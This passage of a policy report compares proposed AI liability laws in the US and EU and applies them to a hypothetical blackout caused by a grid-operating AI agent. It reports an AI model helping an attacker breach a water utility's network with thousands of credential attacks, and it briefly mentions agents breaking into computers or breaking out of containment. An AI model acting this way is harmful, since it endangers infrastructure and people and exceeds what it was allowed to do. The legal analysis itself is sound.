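A developer could not escape liability by showing that the model acted on its own or that the developer followed industry practice. If one developer built a model and another large developer retrained it, the victim could recover full damages from either. Integrators and operators would owe nothing under the act, but negligence and product liability law would still apply to them. Developers could not use contracts to shift their liability under the act to integrators or operators.

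Putting more liability on the developer could weaken the pressure on the distributor to keep its map up to date, because victims would sue the developer first. In the accident model with two companies, making one pay for all the harm led the other to spend nothing on safety, and the total cost was €5.32 million instead of €4.46 million. Negligence claims against the distributor would still be possible, which would reduce this effect.

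Congress could also stop states from adopting the template. In June 2026, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte published a separate draft that would block state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call (2026).

*Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes three legal changes to hold AI companies accountable for their systems' conduct as well as for catastrophic risks. The ARCH Act would do little about conduct, since an agent that breaks into one company's computers seldom causes a catastrophe. The Act also lacks the punitive damages that Weil has proposed for accidents that could have been much worse.

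### Strict liability for the operator

European proposals have mostly started with the operators of AI systems rather than the developers. In October 2020, the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law making the operator of a high-risk AI system liable for harm even if it had been careful. "Operator" included the business using the system and any company that continuously supplied its data and technical support, which could be an integrator. The law would have capped compensation at €2 million for death and injury and €1 million for property damage and certain economic losses.

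The European Parliament asked for strict liability, but the Commission proposed the fault-based AI Liability Directive instead and later withdrew it. In 2025, a study that Andrea Bertolini wrote for the Parliament's legal affairs committee again recommended strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single operator liable to the victim. The Commission has not proposed strict liability in response to either the request or the study.

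The European approach is simpler for blackout victims, who know which company runs their power lines and can usually expect it to be able to pay damages. It is less useful when many operators share a faulty model, because none of them can correct the fault.

### Liability for poor design

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, mixes fault-based and strict liability. A developer would be liable for careless design, careless warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. Someone claiming careless design would generally have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, as under much existing American law. The bill, formally titled *To establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products* (2025), has been with the Senate Judiciary Committee since 29 September 2025.

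The bill's definition of harm includes "financial or reputational injury", so an individual investor in the trading case could sue the makers of the bank's agent, which ordinary product liability does not allow. It is less clear whether the factories could sue, because the bill refers to harm to businesses but gives the right to sue only to individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general.

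The bill would treat both the developer and the integrator as developers. It would hold the distributor liable as a developer if the distributor substantially modified the agent or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, a court would have to release the distributor from a claim under the bill, as long as the developer was part of the case and could pay. If the developer was insolvent or could not be brought into the case, the distributor might have to pay instead.

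The bill would also make unreasonable limits on liability unenforceable in contracts between developers and operators. A court could then ignore the €100,000 cap that protected the integrator in the earlier contract example. Large operators would gain most, because their losses are the ones such caps usually exclude.

Bexis (2025), a lawyer's blog on product liability, criticises the bill for relying on allegations about chatbots that no court had yet confirmed. Another draft bill, the Trump America AI Act, would give both developers and operators a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

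Hawley's newer bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, deals only with hacking. He and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced it by 1 October 2026, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Developers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions when they knew or should have known that an agent could hack, and operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage, according to the Taiwanese report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026).

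Both could face criminal charges as well as lawsuits. The "should have known" standard for developers is unusually low for a crime, since it resembles ordinary negligence.

The act would not apply to the blackout, because the distributor had authorised its agent to switch lines, but it could matter for outside attacks on infrastructure. At the September hearing, Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos described a model that had guided an attacker into a water utility's control network and tried to launch more than 2,800 attacks on its login credentials. Under the act, the utility might have a claim against the model's developer as well as the attacker.

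### Protection in return for disclosure

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, a proposed safe harbour for developers, in June 2025. It would give developers immunity when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or engineer, makes a mistake while using the developer's AI to serve a client. In return, developers would have to publish descriptions of their models and design choices and explain known weaknesses to the professionals.

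The text of the U.S. Senate bill would still allow claims for fraud and knowing misrepresentation. NBC News reported that the bill would not protect developers who act recklessly and would not cover self-driving vehicles.

The bill is based on the assumption that professionals who know a tool's limits can check its output and compensate for any faults the developer discloses. It rewards disclosure, which is useful, but a developer could keep its immunity by publishing an honest list of faults and fixing none of them.

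States have considered broader protection. Illinois bill SB 3444, as proposed in 2026, would shield frontier developers from liability for certain extreme harms if they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill. California's 2025 bill, SB 813, would have given a legal defence to developers certified by approved private bodies. Certification is the better condition, provided that the certifier tests the product and does not depend on the developer for its business.

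Pearson (2026) argues instead for shielding end users from negligence claims because AI models are complex and unpredictable. This makes sense for someone who asks a chatbot for advice at home, but shielding a grid company would remove liability from the party that controls the map and the agent's permissions.

The table compares four of the American bills. The three Senate bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass them first.

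| Question | ARCH Act | AI LEAD Act | AI Agent Accountability Act | RISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose liability changes? | The largest developers' | Developers' and some operators' | Developers' and operators' | Developers' |
| Which harms? | Catastrophes, including significant disruption of infrastructure | Physical, financial, reputational and emotional harm | Hacking | Errors in licensed professionals' work |
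| What standard? | Strict liability | Carelessness, a broken promise or a dangerous defect | Poor precautions for developers, knowledge of recklessness for operators | Immunity unless the developer was reckless or worse |
| Main defence | The model did not cause the harm, or the harm was too small | The product was reasonably safe, or someone else's modification alone caused the harm | The precautions were reasonable | Publication of the required information |
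| What does an operator still owe? | Whatever other laws require | Damages if it modified or misused the system, or if the developer cannot pay | Damages and criminal penalties if it knew of the danger | Whatever other laws require |
| Stage in December 2026 | Template for states | In committee | Introduced | Introduced |

### Paying victims from a fund

A no-fault fund pays victims without deciding whether anyone was careless. *AI Liability Report: The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, recommends more research into combining approaches to liability for AI agents, so that the law protects the public and still encourages responsible innovation.

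The American vaccine programme shows how the "net" could work. Since 1988, a tax on vaccines, now 75 cents per dose for each disease prevented, has paid for a compensation fund. People with certain injuries can claim without proving a defect, and most must apply to the fund before they may sue a manufacturer. The programme pays $250,000 for a death.

A similar fund for infrastructure agents could pay the ventilator patient's family within months, even if nobody could reconstruct what the agent had read. Legislators could also let it pay the factories, because a fund need not follow the courts' rule on pure economic loss. Paying the factories would add €6 million to the about €1.3 million for the family and the households.

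How the fund is financed matters as much as the benefits it pays. Suppose each operator pays the same yearly levy per agent. In the accident model, expected harm is €3.16 million when an operator spends the right amount on safety, so the levy would have to be about that much. No single operator could noticeably lower its own levy by being careful. If all operators stopped spending on safety, expected harm and the levy would each rise to €10 million.

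A fund can reduce this problem by charging riskier agents more or by reclaiming money from careless companies. California's wildfire fund reclaims money, but a cap on repayments limits the effect. Both methods require some of the investigation that a no-fault fund is meant to avoid.

### The case against wider liability

Critics can object that the phrase "reasonable precautions" in the AI Agent Accountability Act is too vague. A developer that tests a model's hacking skills cannot know in advance how much isolation a jury will consider reasonable, and a wrong guess could lead to criminal charges. The developer might therefore cancel tests that would have made the model safer. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, told Johnson that only the first company whose agents broke out could say it had not known this was possible, which partly answers the objection. Each published incident makes the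 standard clearer, but companies whose managers could go to prison would still prefer a written standard.

Strict liability removes the question of reasonable care, but it has its own uncertainties. Under the ARCH Act, for instance, a developer's entire liability could depend on whether a court considers a power cut "significant".

The cost to small developers is a good objection to the AI LEAD Act. The bill defines an AI system to include almost any software that makes predictions with a statistical model, and it has no exemption for small companies or unpaid open-source work. A student who published a tool for forecasting electricity demand could face a federal lawsuit. The simplest solution is to exempt non-commercial open-source software, as the EU's product liability directive does. The ARCH Act avoids the problem by covering only companies with very large training runs.

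Open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download, are harder to deal with. The ARCH Act would make a large developer liable for foreseeable catastrophes during the five years after release, including those caused by other people's modified versions, even though the developer could not recall the model or monitor its use. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban such models because they help defenders and increase transparency, 葉 reports. The best reply is that developers should take more care before a release that nobody can reverse. This argument is convincing for a model that could help someone attack a power grid, but less so if the threat of liability also stops developers from releasing useful models with little potential for harm.

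Courts also have limited expertise. A jury might have to decide whether different training data would have kept one switch closed, and its verdict could influence the design of every later model. LawAI, a legal research institute, told senators in 2023 that courts can consider only the case before them and may respond slowly. However, juries already decide cases about aircraft and medicines with the help of experts. They also see a detailed record of a real failure, while regulators writing rules in advance have to imagine one. Under strict liability, a jury would have less to decide because it would not need to judge the training.

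Several Republican senators at the September hearing worried more about falling behind China. The AI LEAD Act would reduce American companies' disadvantage in their home market by requiring foreign developers to appoint someone in the United States to receive lawsuits before they can sell there. It would not help American companies that compete abroad against rivals with lower legal costs.

### The blackout under the ARCH Act and the RISE Act

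Suppose the blackout happens in a state that has adopted the ARCH Act, and the developer's training runs were large enough for the act to apply. One death and €2.3 million of property damage are far below the act's thresholds, so the claimants would have to show a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The act uses a federal definition of critical infrastructure, which covers systems so vital that losing them would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy or public health. A nine-hour local power cut probably does not meet that definition, but the claimants could argue that the grid as a whole is vital and that cutting off 40,000 customers significantly disrupts it.

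If the court agreed, the developer would owe the family the full €1 million under the ARCH Act, without any finding that its model was defective, as well as the households' €300,000. In the earlier example, it bore €200,000 of the family's €1 million award, and only after such a finding. The act would let it seek contributions from other large developers but not from the distributor, so it would have to rely on ordinary state law for a claim against the distributor.

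Even the distributor could try to claim €2 million for its transformers, although its own map may have caused the damage. The factories could claim too, because the act does not expressly exclude pure economic loss. A court might still reject their claims, since strict liability for dangerous activities traditionally covers harm to people and property. If every claim succeeded, the developer would owe €9.3 million. The state's attorney general could also seek civil penalties, which have no upper limit in cases involving critical infrastructure.

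The RISE Act would not affect liability for the original blackout, because the agent opened the switch itself and no licensed professional was using it to serve a client. If the model had only drafted the switching plan, and a licensed engineer from an outside firm had approved it for the distributor, a developer that had published the required information would be immune.

Suppose that, without immunity, a court would have assigned 20% of the fault to the developer, 30% to the engineer's firm and 50% to the distributor. If the developer is immune and state law divides its €200,000 between the other two in proportion to their shares, the firm pays €375,000 and the distributor €625,000. If state law still assigns the developer a share of the fault, the family receives only €800,000. Developers would therefore have a financial reason to want a licensed engineer between the agent and the switch,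 even if the engineer saw the same out-of-date map and could not have noticed the mistake.
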